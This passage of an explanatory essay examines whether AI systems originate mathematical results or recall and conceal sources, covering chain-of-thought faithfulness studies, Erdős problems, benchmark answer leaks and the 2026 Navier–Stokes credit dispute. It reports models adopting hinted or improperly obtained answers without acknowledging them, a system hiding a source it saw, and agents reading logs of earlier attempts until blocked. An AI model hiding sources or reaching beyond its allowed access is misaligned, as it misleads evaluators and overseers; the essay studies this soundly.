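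Those figures appear in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which extends the experiment to 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without help, then answered them again with a hint pointing to a wrong option that Young had picked at random. If the model switched to that option, Young counted it as influenced by the hint and used another language model to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. Across 10,276 such cases, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied with the kind of hint.

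| What the hint claimed | Answers that switched | Share acknowledging the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this from the answer key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

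The hint about the answer key comes closest to solution laundering. In about a fifth of the cases where this hint changed the answer, the model adopted an answer described in the question as improperly obtained and did not acknowledge this in its reasoning. The suggested answer was always wrong, so these models were giving reasons for a wrong answer they had been given.

AI systems may acknowledge a hint even less often when it leads to a correct answer. Young describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 a set of 445 logical puzzles with hints. The model reported 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If other systems behave similarly, an agent would be least likely to mention a source that had led it to the right answer. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning made models use hints more, the models mentioned the hints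 less than 2% of the time.

The exact percentages are uncertain. When Young judged the same 10,276 cases a second way, the result was 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in this experiment, nearly twice the figure that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and different standards of judgement could explain the gap. A model may also switch to the suggested option by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for it to acknowledge. Such chance switches matter most for the hint about an earlier conversation, which changed only about 11% of answers and had the lowest rate of acknowledgement.

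Researchers also disagree about what an unmentioned hint shows. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, from tests on small and medium-sized models, that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to consider an option, which the model then supports with reasons that do affect its choice. The reasoning would be genuine but would not fully explain where the answer came from. Cardano's account of his proofs would have had a similar gap if he had left out that Tartaglia gave him the rule.

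People who see only the final answer learn even less. Young searched for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression. But the models were instructed to select one option, so they may have left out the hint just because their answers were short.

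A model's chain of thought may not describe how it reached its answer, even when nobody supplied that answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes work by Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text and found that the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. In another study, between 30% and 60% of the written steps had little effect on the answers to mathematical questions. A mismatch between a derivation and the process behind it is therefore weak evidence that a model started from a known answer, since the mismatch also occurs when no answer was supplied. Outsiders cannot easily check how far these results apply to the newest commercial systems, because the leading developers do not publish their models' raw reasoning.

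### Recall without recognition

A system can hide a source only if it in some sense has the source available, and it may not when the material comes from training. Tony Feng and others at Google DeepMind and several universities ran into this problem when they used an AI agent on the conjectures of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left well over a thousand open questions when he died in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists these problems online and marks each as open or solved.

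In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave the agent, Aletheia, the 700 problems then marked as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). They graded 200 of its answers as definitely right or wrong. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had intended. In five of the 13 cases, Aletheia had found an already published solution. Four solutions, some of them only partial, appeared to be new. In the other four cases, Aletheia presented correct arguments without a source, and people then found earlier solutions in the literature.

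Feng and colleagues searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning and saw no sign that it had taken these four solutions directly from the published ones. But the underlying model could have absorbed them during training, perhaps through other texts that repeated them. They call this risk "subconscious plagiarism", a metaphor for unrecognised recall. In the Mythos Preview case, the system saw the source while working and decided to hide it, whereas here the model would have learned the solutions during training, so the logs would not show where they came from.

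Erdős problem 397 shows how hard it is to tell recall from rediscovery. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and later GPT-5.2 Pro, together with a proof-checking system called Aristotle, found the same one. People then noticed that nearly the same problem had appeared in a competition. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) identifies it as the third problem on the first day of China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both systems may have absorbed the published solution, or the counterexample may be simple enough for any capable solver to find, and it would look the same in either case.

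Finding the earlier solutions took Feng and colleagues longer than any other part of the project. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as experts searched the literature. The community register of AI work on Erdős problems, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises, suggests that this is common. In about three out of ten cases where people had played no significant part and knew of no comparable earlier work at the start, somebody later found some (24 of 81 on one count and 25 of 86 on another). Comparable work need not contain the same solution, so this doesn't mean that the systems recalled three results in ten.

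Failing to find an earlier solution also proves little. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a search by a forum member who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved first. This time the search found nothing, but according to the paper, an earlier solution might still exist.

### Ten problems that GPT-5 had not solved

In October 2025, people, not GPT-5 itself, created the false impression that it had solved open mathematical problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the episode began with modest posts about using GPT-5 to search the mathematical literature. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

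Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, which his website listed as "open" only because he was unaware of a solution. Weil deleted his post. According to Nusca (2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*), OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) later described the result accurately, as the discovery of published solutions to ten problems.

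By Bloom's account, the model had found references, as a good literature search should. People left out the sources when they described the result, but some of the criticism wrongly fell on the model. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had copied answers from the internet and presented them as its own. It is therefore not enough for an agent to name its sources if the person reporting its work leaves them out.

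Another Erdős problem, number 333, shows that AI systems can give the same answer with or without its source. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that on Christmas morning 2025, the undergraduate Kevin Barreto posted a proof that he and Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. They believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper, and Barreto admitted the mistake. A different AI system, Aletheia, had already found the existing solution in the literature.

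Not every success can come from looking up a finished answer. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Erdős had made in 1946 and that mathematicians generally believed. No counterexample was known before then. Bloom told The Indian Express that this differed from the October episode because the model had understood existing papers well enough to apply them in new ways. Whether using ideas it had learned makes the result less its own is a further question.

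### When the derivation is valid

The proof that 641 divides 2³² + 1 is correct even if its author got the number from a book. Likewise, a valid derivation of the engineer's algorithm would still be valid if the agent had looked up the algorithm first, but it would not show that the agent can discover such algorithms.

A simple formula shows how much this can distort a test score. Let c be the share of questions for which the system finds the answer, l its accuracy on those questions, and s the accuracy it would have had on them without finding the answer. Then

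increase in score = c(l − s)

On MedMCQA, c was about 0.24 and l was 0.975. If the 84.4% accuracy on questions without leaked answers is a fair estimate of s, the leaks raised the score by only about three percentage points, because the agent could answer most of the questions anyway. If a system could solve only 5% of a set of hard research problems, but found and used answers just as often, its score would rise from 5% to about 27%. Leaks therefore inflate scores most on problems that a system can rarely solve, which are the best problems for testing whether it can discover anything.

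A derivation that hides where its answer came from can also mislead people about how to search. Someone who thought the proof about 641 showed how that factor was found might search for others by trying numbers that can be written in two convenient ways. Euler's theorem about multiples of 64 would be far more useful, but the proof does not mention it.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that we want "the right answer for the right reason" so that we can trust these systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it more productive to talk about what the systems can do. His attitude is reasonable for a single result that anyone can check, but not for deciding whether to rely on a system for unsolved problems.

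## When does an AI system count as solving a problem itself if all its knowledge was learned?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If this is true of every computer, no AI agent can give the delivery firm an algorithm the agent found by itself.

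Alan Turing replied in 1950 that the same doubt applies to people, since nobody can be certain that a person's original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". In the same paper he proposed building a machine that would learn like a child. Language models are closer to that proposal than to Babbage's machine, because the people who train them do not write down the solutions the models later produce.

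Turing's reply shows that someone who learned from others can still originate something, but it gives no test for when they have. Tartaglia and Fior had both learned their algebra from other people, but only Tartaglia found the rule for cubics himself. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished ideas that are new to the person who comes up with them from ideas that are new in history. Origination requires only the first kind of newness, so Tartaglia originated the rule even though del Ferro already had it.

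But a rule learned from a letter is also new to the reader, so newness alone does not distinguish Tartaglia from Cardano. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner treats originality as independence from an original, meaning that the author did not copy the idea from an existing one. On this account, an original idea can have many causes, including years of teaching, as long as an existing version of the idea is not one of them.

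### What the solver already had

An agent's information set is everything it had access to, in training and while working, before it produced a solution. The agent originated the solution if the solution was not in this set and the agent reached it by its own search or reasoning. Under this definition, an agent that learned general packing methods from textbooks can still originate the firm's algorithm, but an agent that read the engineer's file cannot. The firm can state its demand more precisely by replacing "by itself" with a list of what the agent may use.

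The definition is harder to apply to a language model than to an agent with a folder of files. Outsiders rarely know everything in the training data, and a model may retain nothing from a document it processed once among billions. The firm could count everything the model was trained on, or only what it can still reproduce. Counting everything is safer for measuring discovery, though it will sometimes deny a model credit for a solution it worked out itself.

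An information set can also contain a solution that needs few changes to fit the problem. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) reports that some systems in the second round of First Proof translated a published proof of a similar result, keeping even its notation, without citing it. No copy of the requested proof existed, but the systems had little left to do, so it makes sense to grade cases by how much the solver had to add.

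| What the information set contains | What the solver must add | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The solution | Nothing beyond finding or recalling it | The agent that read the engineer's file |
| The solution to a neighbouring problem | Noticing the similarity and translating the terms | The translated proofs in First Proof |
| All the necessary tools, in separate places | Choosing the tools and making them work together | The 2026 unit-distance construction |
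| Only some of the necessary concepts | A new concept | The numbers with negative squares that made Tartaglia's rule work for x³ = 9x + 10 |

The boundaries between these grades are vague, because any proof combines known steps and a new concept usually builds on earlier ones. A numerical measure would help, and mathematicians have suggested one.

### The length of a hint

Timothy Gowers describes an informal measure in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, which includes personal reflections from nine mathematicians. He asks how long a hint experts would need in order to reconstruct a proof. If the hint is k bits long (a bit is one answer to a yes-or-no question) and the experts then need time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

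2ᵏ + t

The first term is there because experts who lack a k-bit hint can try all 2ᵏ possible hints. Suppose a 10-bit hint leaves 500 steps of work, while a 20-bit hint leaves 50. The shorter hint gives 1,024 + 500 = 1,524, and the longer one gives more than a million, so the shorter hint is the better guide to the difficulty.

Gowers adds that a hint should count for more if it is surprising. "Look for a counterexample" seems to be worth one bit, because the alternative is to look for a proof. But an expert who thinks a conjecture has only a 1 in 100 chance of being false learns −log₂(1/100), or about 6.6 bits, from being told to look for a counterexample. The rumour that reached Tartaglia can be valued in the same way, since Pacioli had given him reason to doubt that a solution existed.

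Gowers calls his idea "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No program can calculate this for every object, because that would require determining which shorter programs eventually print the object and which run forever. Length alone would also be a poor measure of difficulty, which is why the time t matters. A short program that checks every possible formal proof in order will eventually find any proof that exists, so almost no theorem would need a long hint.

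A time limit rules out programs that run forever, but finding an exact answer is still infeasible because someone would have to try every possible hint on the same solver, and the number of possible hints doubles with each extra bit. Human experts also can't forget one hint before trying the next.

An AI model can attempt the same problem many times without remembering earlier attempts, so researchers could at least estimate how much a particular hint helps. If a model solves a problem in one of 1,000 attempts without the hint and in half its attempts with it, the hint has multiplied its chance of success by 500, or about nine bits. That figure would apply only to that model and that hint, and a hint containing less information might help as much.

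### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. We can get more pairs by choosing a longer distance and shrinking the grid until that distance equals one unit. For example, 65 is the sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point far enough from the edge has 16 others at distance √65.

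Numbers with more such sums give each point more partners but require a larger grid. Erdős showed that the number of pairs can grow at least as fast as n to the power 1 + c/log log n, where c is a positive constant. This exponent approaches 1 as n increases. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount, but the OpenAI model found arrangements that do.

Alon and colleagues give a simplified proof in which the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin then raised the exponent to 1.014114. The best known upper bound is 4/3.

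The model's construction generalises the grid. Each grid point can stand for a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Arul Shankar explains that Erdős kept this number system fixed and used more and more primes, whereas the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems. Number theorists already knew how to build suitable sequences of such systems, and had used similar sequences to construct codes and pack spheres. Alon and colleagues describe letting the number systems grow without limit as new.

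Sawin explains why people may have missed this. The obvious generalisation of Erdős's grid uses one fixed, larger number system. Every such system gives the same bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size increase but found the idea "very scary", because the calculations are hard to control and often lead nowhere.

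Gowers sketches the hints an expert might have needed: to look for a counterexample, to try to generalise Erdős's grid, and then to use number systems of increasing size with primes that stay bounded. Sawin suggested the last hint and thought it would still leave substantial work. Gowers guesses that the hints are fairly short in total, since many of the ideas were already in the literature. He thinks a related proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, about the number of different distances between points, would have needed much longer hints.

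The mathematicians made these estimates after seeing the answer, which makes a hint look more natural. Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. But she adds that nobody had a reason to assemble them for this purpose. Deciding to look for one was therefore part of the model's contribution.

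Mathematicians differ more in emphasis than in substance about how original the result is. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's, and says that learning this somewhat reduced his surprise. Shankar thinks the proof shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. His evidence includes the chain of thought, in which the model tried ideas from many areas and mostly looked for a counterexample, then became methodical once it reached the crucial idea.

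Wood objects that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work. If a person had omitted those citations, readers would assume the person did not know the work and had arrived at the ideas independently. They cannot assume this of a model that has processed most of the literature. Victor Wang thinks the chain of thought probably shows the model using the work of Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. The model can still have originated the construction as a new combination of known tools, but not every idea within it.

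### A random walk through the divisors

Another result from 2026 concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The primes form one, and so do 6, 10 and 15. Erdős measured the size of such a set by adding up 1/(a log a) for every number a in it. He conjectured with András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi that if all the numbers in the set are large, the total can exceed 1 only slightly. The best proven limit had been about 1.399.

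Liam Price, who had also worked on the mistaken claim about Erdős problem 333, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro "without other information", as Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) puts it. The model found a proof in about 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. The method that grew out of it, described by Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, works as follows:

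1. Start at a number n and repeatedly divide by a randomly chosen prime power until reaching 1. A power of the prime p has probability log p / log n. From 12, the walk moves to 6 with probability 0.28, to 3 with probability 0.28, and to 4 with probability 0.44.
2. Each number in the walk divides the ones before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. The probabilities that the walk visits the different members of the set therefore add up to at most 1.
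3. Choose the starting points so that the walk visits each large number a with probability of at least about 1/(a log a). The sum of these terms then cannot be much more than 1.

Random walks and these probabilities are both standard tools. Alexeev and colleagues find, in retrospect, that much of the earlier work implicitly used a simpler walk, one that always divides by the largest prime factor. The new method replaces that fixed choice with a random one. Earlier researchers had not described their proofs as walks at all, so this change was less obvious than its short description suggests. Alexeev and colleagues say the method seems to have escaped notice since Erdős's 1935 paper on the subject, and they use it to settle several other conjectures.

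Terence Tao, a co-author, wrote that the model's work revealed a previously undescribed connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the method appears to be new for problems of this kind. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, writes that AI systems mostly rehash techniques from the literature, but that mathematicians saw glimpses of original thought in this case.

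On the graded scale, the proof is also a new combination of known tools, but it comes closer to a new concept than the unit-distance construction does, because other proofs can now use the walk. The evidence that it is new is also better than usual, because coauthor Jared Duker Lichtman had proved the previous best limit and knew the literature well.

As with Cardano, the credit depends on the piece of work. An autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro produced the initial proof about sets of large numbers. For a shorter proof of a different conjecture, people contributed the downward chain of divisors and suggested two of the lemmas, and the model helped with the rest. The human authors wrote and checked the final versions of all the proofs.

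### Models that had not read the answer

Once a model has produced a solution, experts must search the literature to judge whether it is original. Researchers could instead train a model only on text written before a discovery, so that it could not have learned the answer, and then test whether it makes the discovery. For example, they could test whether a model trained only on text written up to 1906 can arrive at Einstein's general theory of relativity.

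Such an experiment is hard to do well. Less text survives from earlier periods, so the model may fail because it is weak, not because the discovery requires something that models lack. Later knowledge can also get into the training data through a wrongly dated document or a modern introduction to an old book. Even the wording of the question may reveal part of the answer. For example, asking the model whether gravity could be a form of acceleration would give it Einstein's main idea.

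Ordinary models offer an easier version of this test, because each model's training stops at some date. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,214 papers accepted by ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. For each paper, one model rewrote the abstract as a problem statement that left out the solution. Another model then proposed a solution without web access or other sources. It revised its draft in response to its own criticisms and those of a separate critic.

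Another model judged the results in two ways. The success rate is the share of problems for which the proposal appeared both feasible and complete. The rediscovery rate is how often a successful proposal also matched the method in the published paper. With GPT-OSS-120B as the solver and its own critic, the success rate was about 74% and the rediscovery rate about 19%. The two other models tested had success rates of 31% to 44% and rediscovery rates of 6% to 8%.

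Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models were solving problems rather than just recalling solutions. The low rediscovery rate shows that the models seldom reproduced the particular paper behind each problem, but a proposal that differs from that paper may still come from another. For a problem about making predictions on networks more reliable, both solvers proposed well-established statistical methods, which would fall near the bottom of the graded scale.

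A match with a published idea is as ambiguous as it was for Erdős problem 397. On a problem about memory for hierarchical data, two models independently arrived at the published idea of using a curved geometry, but their training data may have suggested it to both. Some of the papers may also have been available before training ended.

To avoid this problem, Mishra and colleagues asked 20 researchers to compare models' proposals for newer problems, from ICLR 2026, with the published solutions, without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, the researchers preferred the models' proposals 73.5% of the time for solving the problem and 65.2% of the time for originality. However, the researchers often disagreed, and nobody had implemented any of the proposals, so even those that looked original and workable might fail in practice.

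*AInstein* found that the models did worst when a solution required an idea from a distant field. For example, one published paper had sped up AI agents by borrowing a technique from computer processors, which predict the next instruction and start on it early, but neither model produced this idea. This is unlikely to be a general limit, because the two mathematical results of 2026 both used tools that specialists in the problem had not been using.

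*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes an attempt to rediscover the unit-distance construction. A group of agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the problem without internet access, so they could not look up the solution. Over 15 rounds, they passed on partial results, objections and failed attempts, and produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. This would be good evidence of origination if the model's training ended before May 2026, when the solution appeared. But the people who chose the problem already knew that the conjecture was false, and would have had to avoid conveying even that to the agents.

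Open problems avoid the need for a cut-off date, provided they really are open. In *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026) collected 29 problems that ask for a simple rule to explain a family of polynomials. Mathematicians took eight years to find one such rule in an earlier case. OpenAI's researchers have obtained proposed solutions to several of the problems, but these solutions still need to be verified. Cainelli and colleagues say that a correct solution would demonstrate genuine reasoning, because none exists in any training data. A correct solution would rule out verbatim recall, but the solver might still have adapted it from the solution to a neighbouring problem.

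### Tracing an answer to its sources

If researchers have the training data, they can try to trace an answer back to it. The simplest method is to search for passages that share long strings of words with the answer. This can expose copying, but it misses a proof that the model has reworded or translated into different notation.

Another approach asks how a document affected the model. The influence of a document z on an answer y can be defined as

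influence = log P(y, trained with z) − log P(y, trained without z)

where P is the probability that the model gives the answer. If leaving out the document would halve this probability, its influence is log 2. Training a large model again for every document would cost far too much, so researchers use approximations.

Even exact influence values could mislead. Suppose ten textbooks explain the same trick. Removing any one of them would hardly change the model, so each has almost no influence, but the model might never have found the trick if all ten were removed. High influence doesn't prove copying either, because a document that taught the model a general method could also have high influence. Tracing works best when a solution appeared in one distinctive place. It can't show that a model invented something whose parts are scattered across thousands of documents.

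Porto compares a new theorem with the published literature instead of with the model's training data. His program, AViD, uses a language model to translate the theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It searches for the theorem in Lean's main library and in two collections that together hold more than 17 million mathematical statements, then has a language model judge the closest matches. It ignores work published later than the paper it is checking. The program also runs Lean's automatic tools on the theorem and counts it as trivial if they can prove it.

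AViD can also compare two proofs by the earlier results they rely on. If A and B are the sets of results that the proofs use, then

distance = 1 − (number in both A and B) / (number in A or B or both)

Two proofs that each use four results and share three have a distance of 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. This distance might help identify a translated proof, which uses the same results in different words. Porto tested this part only in isolation, because his trials on real papers used statements without proofs.

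Those trials used papers withdrawn because someone else had already proved the result. They revealed two problems that a better program would not easily solve. Lean can accept a translation that differs in meaning from the original theorem, and the earlier result is often too old to appear in the collections. A match is therefore more informative than a failure to find one, because a person can check it by reading the earlier theorem.

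### Recombining ideas and forming hypotheses

Some researchers doubt that language models can do more than recombine what they have learned. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) grants that the models can find patterns in data (induction) and derive consequences from assumptions (deduction), but argues that they cannot leap to a new hypothesis that would explain something puzzling (abduction).

Zahavy's example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it, Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every observation. The main exception was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learned by reducing its errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Einstein instead imagined what a person would feel in a falling or accelerating enclosure, and concluded that gravity and acceleration were locally the same. Zahavy thinks a current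 model could plausibly have derived the theory from Einstein's assumptions, but could not have come up with the assumptions. He suggests it would need a simulated physical world to experiment in.

Zahavy identifies a real difference between deriving a theory and choosing its starting points, but relies on one exceptional discovery and does not test a model. Einstein also drew heavily on the knowledge available to him. Ernst Mach had questioned the special status of unaccelerated motion, and Marcel Grossmann helped Einstein with the mathematics of curved spaces.

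Rowstron and Chadha (2026) partly answer this question in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*. At the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, they built five virtual worlds whose laws differ from those on Earth. Each world has about five rules, which they keep secret so that no model can learn them in training. A system of AI agents proposes hypotheses, chooses experiments, runs them with simulated instruments and submits a theory.

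GPT-5.5 discovered all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash discovered two. In the causal relationships world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, physics or genetics world. These are the best of three runs, and the scoring ignored false rules the models added, so the results may overstate the models' performance. In early runs, some agents also tried to read the logs of previous attempts, until Rowstron and Chadha blocked access.

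The agents in these worlds formed hypotheses that fitted new evidence, and they could not have recalled the rules. But they could run as many experiments as they liked within a day, and the results contradicted each wrong hypothesis. Zahavy argues that Einstein had hardly any such results to guide him. The mathematical discoveries do not directly refute Zahavy's argument either, since he limits his proposal to the physical sciences. But they show that a system can choose an unpopular hypothesis, such as that Erdős was wrong about unit distances, and persist with it until it works.

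Even if Zahavy is right about general relativity, current models could still originate some solutions. Tartaglia found his rule without inventing a new kind of number, and most human discoveries also use existing concepts. An agent could find the delivery firm a better way to load its vans by combining packing methods it learned in training.

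## Why did a computer-checked proof leave the origin of its ideas in dispute?

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. No solution had been published, but two mathematicians had just solved a closely related problem, partly with OpenAI's software. One of them asked whether their unpublished drafts had reached the model.

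### The problem and the proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves, treating it as continuous instead of a collection of molecules. The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

The Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution. Under the official wording, a solution can be either a proof that flows stay smooth or an example of one that blows up, and the example may include a smooth outside force pushing the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents found such an example. About 10,000 of them, running at once on an unreleased OpenAI model, had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. They produced about 130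 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

TNW's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the Lean version, so nobody has to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics. People still have to confirm that the statement in the code matches the official problem. Gamburd mentions a 17 September report that somebody had rebuilt the Lean proof and audited its axioms, but by 20 September he had found no announcement that an outsider had completed every check a referee would want. The Clay Institute said only that the problem had "apparently been settled".

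The Lean proof also differs from the 166-page paper. In one lemma, the paper controls m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean code needs m + 5 because it uses a different infinite series. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found this mismatch and another, where both the estimate and the argument for it differ. They do not claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

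In a simpler example from Bastounis and colleagues, a user gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof incorrectly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to put the argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone reading only the Lean version could not tell that the original argument was faulty.

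A correct proof does not show who thought of it. Here it is also unclear which of two proofs to compare with the mathematicians' drafts.

### What each side says

The mathematicians are Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Willison (2026) writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they had worked together for almost a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's programming tool Codex. In August they proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), can blow up under a smooth outside force.

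| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Alpöge and Buckmaster obtain their Euler result |
| 22 August | They verify it in Lean |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training its new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and begins its own effort |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents reach a Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and contacts the pair about a joint announcement |
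| 7 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster publish, shortly before midnight |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes |

Scientific American reported that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI concentrated on outside forces, an often ignored part of the problem, after learning of the pair's work. He also asked OpenAI whether its model had seen or trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. Willison quotes him as saying that the company told him the model did not look up user data but gave no answer about training. Buckmaster says he does not know whether the model used their data.

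OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also says the proofs differ significantly, and recognises that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force.

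The two sides disagree about how much people contributed to OpenAI's result. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, told Alpöge that the model had needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue. Bubeck says in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* that his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not meaningfully contribute to the mathematics.

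By OpenAI's own account, staff chose the problems and set separate groups of agents to look for a proof and a disproof. After some agents solved a version of the Euler problem, staff gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. They later used Codex to gather the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. People can direct a search like this without supplying any mathematics, so Bubeck's claim about expertise may well be true. But the instructions could also contain a hint, so their exact wording and timing matter. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts.

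### What the dates allow

Both sides agree that OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour about the pair, so the dates cannot show that the two projects were independent. They could have shown this if OpenAI had finished before 15 August.

Training started on 28 August, 13 days after the pair got their Euler proof. By then they had been putting drafts into Codex for much longer than that. Their work could have been in the training data, but the dates do not show that it was.

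Dated prompts would help test Buckmaster's allegation about outside forces. OpenAI says it assigned agents to all four official versions of the problem, including the two that allow a force. If the earliest prompts confirm this, OpenAI did not need the pair's work to know to include the forced versions. A prompt that singled out those versions soon after news of the pair's method arrived would support Buckmaster.

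### A shared public source

Both groups relied heavily on the published work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes their method, which combines an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into a new solution that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough, which the official problem does not allow. Both AI-assisted groups appear to have solved the remaining problem of keeping the combined force smooth.

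The proofs could resemble each other because the agents drew on published work. Suppose that agents would choose this method 80% of the time after reading only the published papers, and 100% of the time if they had also learned from the pair's drafts. If the chance that the drafts influenced the agents were 50% beforehand, finding the method in OpenAI's proof would raise it only to about 56%. It would be much stronger evidence of influence if both groups had smoothed the force using the same peculiar detail and that detail appeared in no published paper.

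The differences between the Euler results favour OpenAI. Its agents cannot simply have copied the pair's published result, because that result needs an outside force and the agents found a flow that blows up without one. OpenAI's Euler paper also cites Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which gives a public source for some of the background.

The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to judge. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the proof followed a method similar to the pair's, though Bubeck denied that their work had influenced it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". According to Gamburd, Alpöge said that the proof looked more like "another Euler blowup proof we had". If so, comparing OpenAI's proof only with what the pair published in September would leave out the most relevant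 draft.

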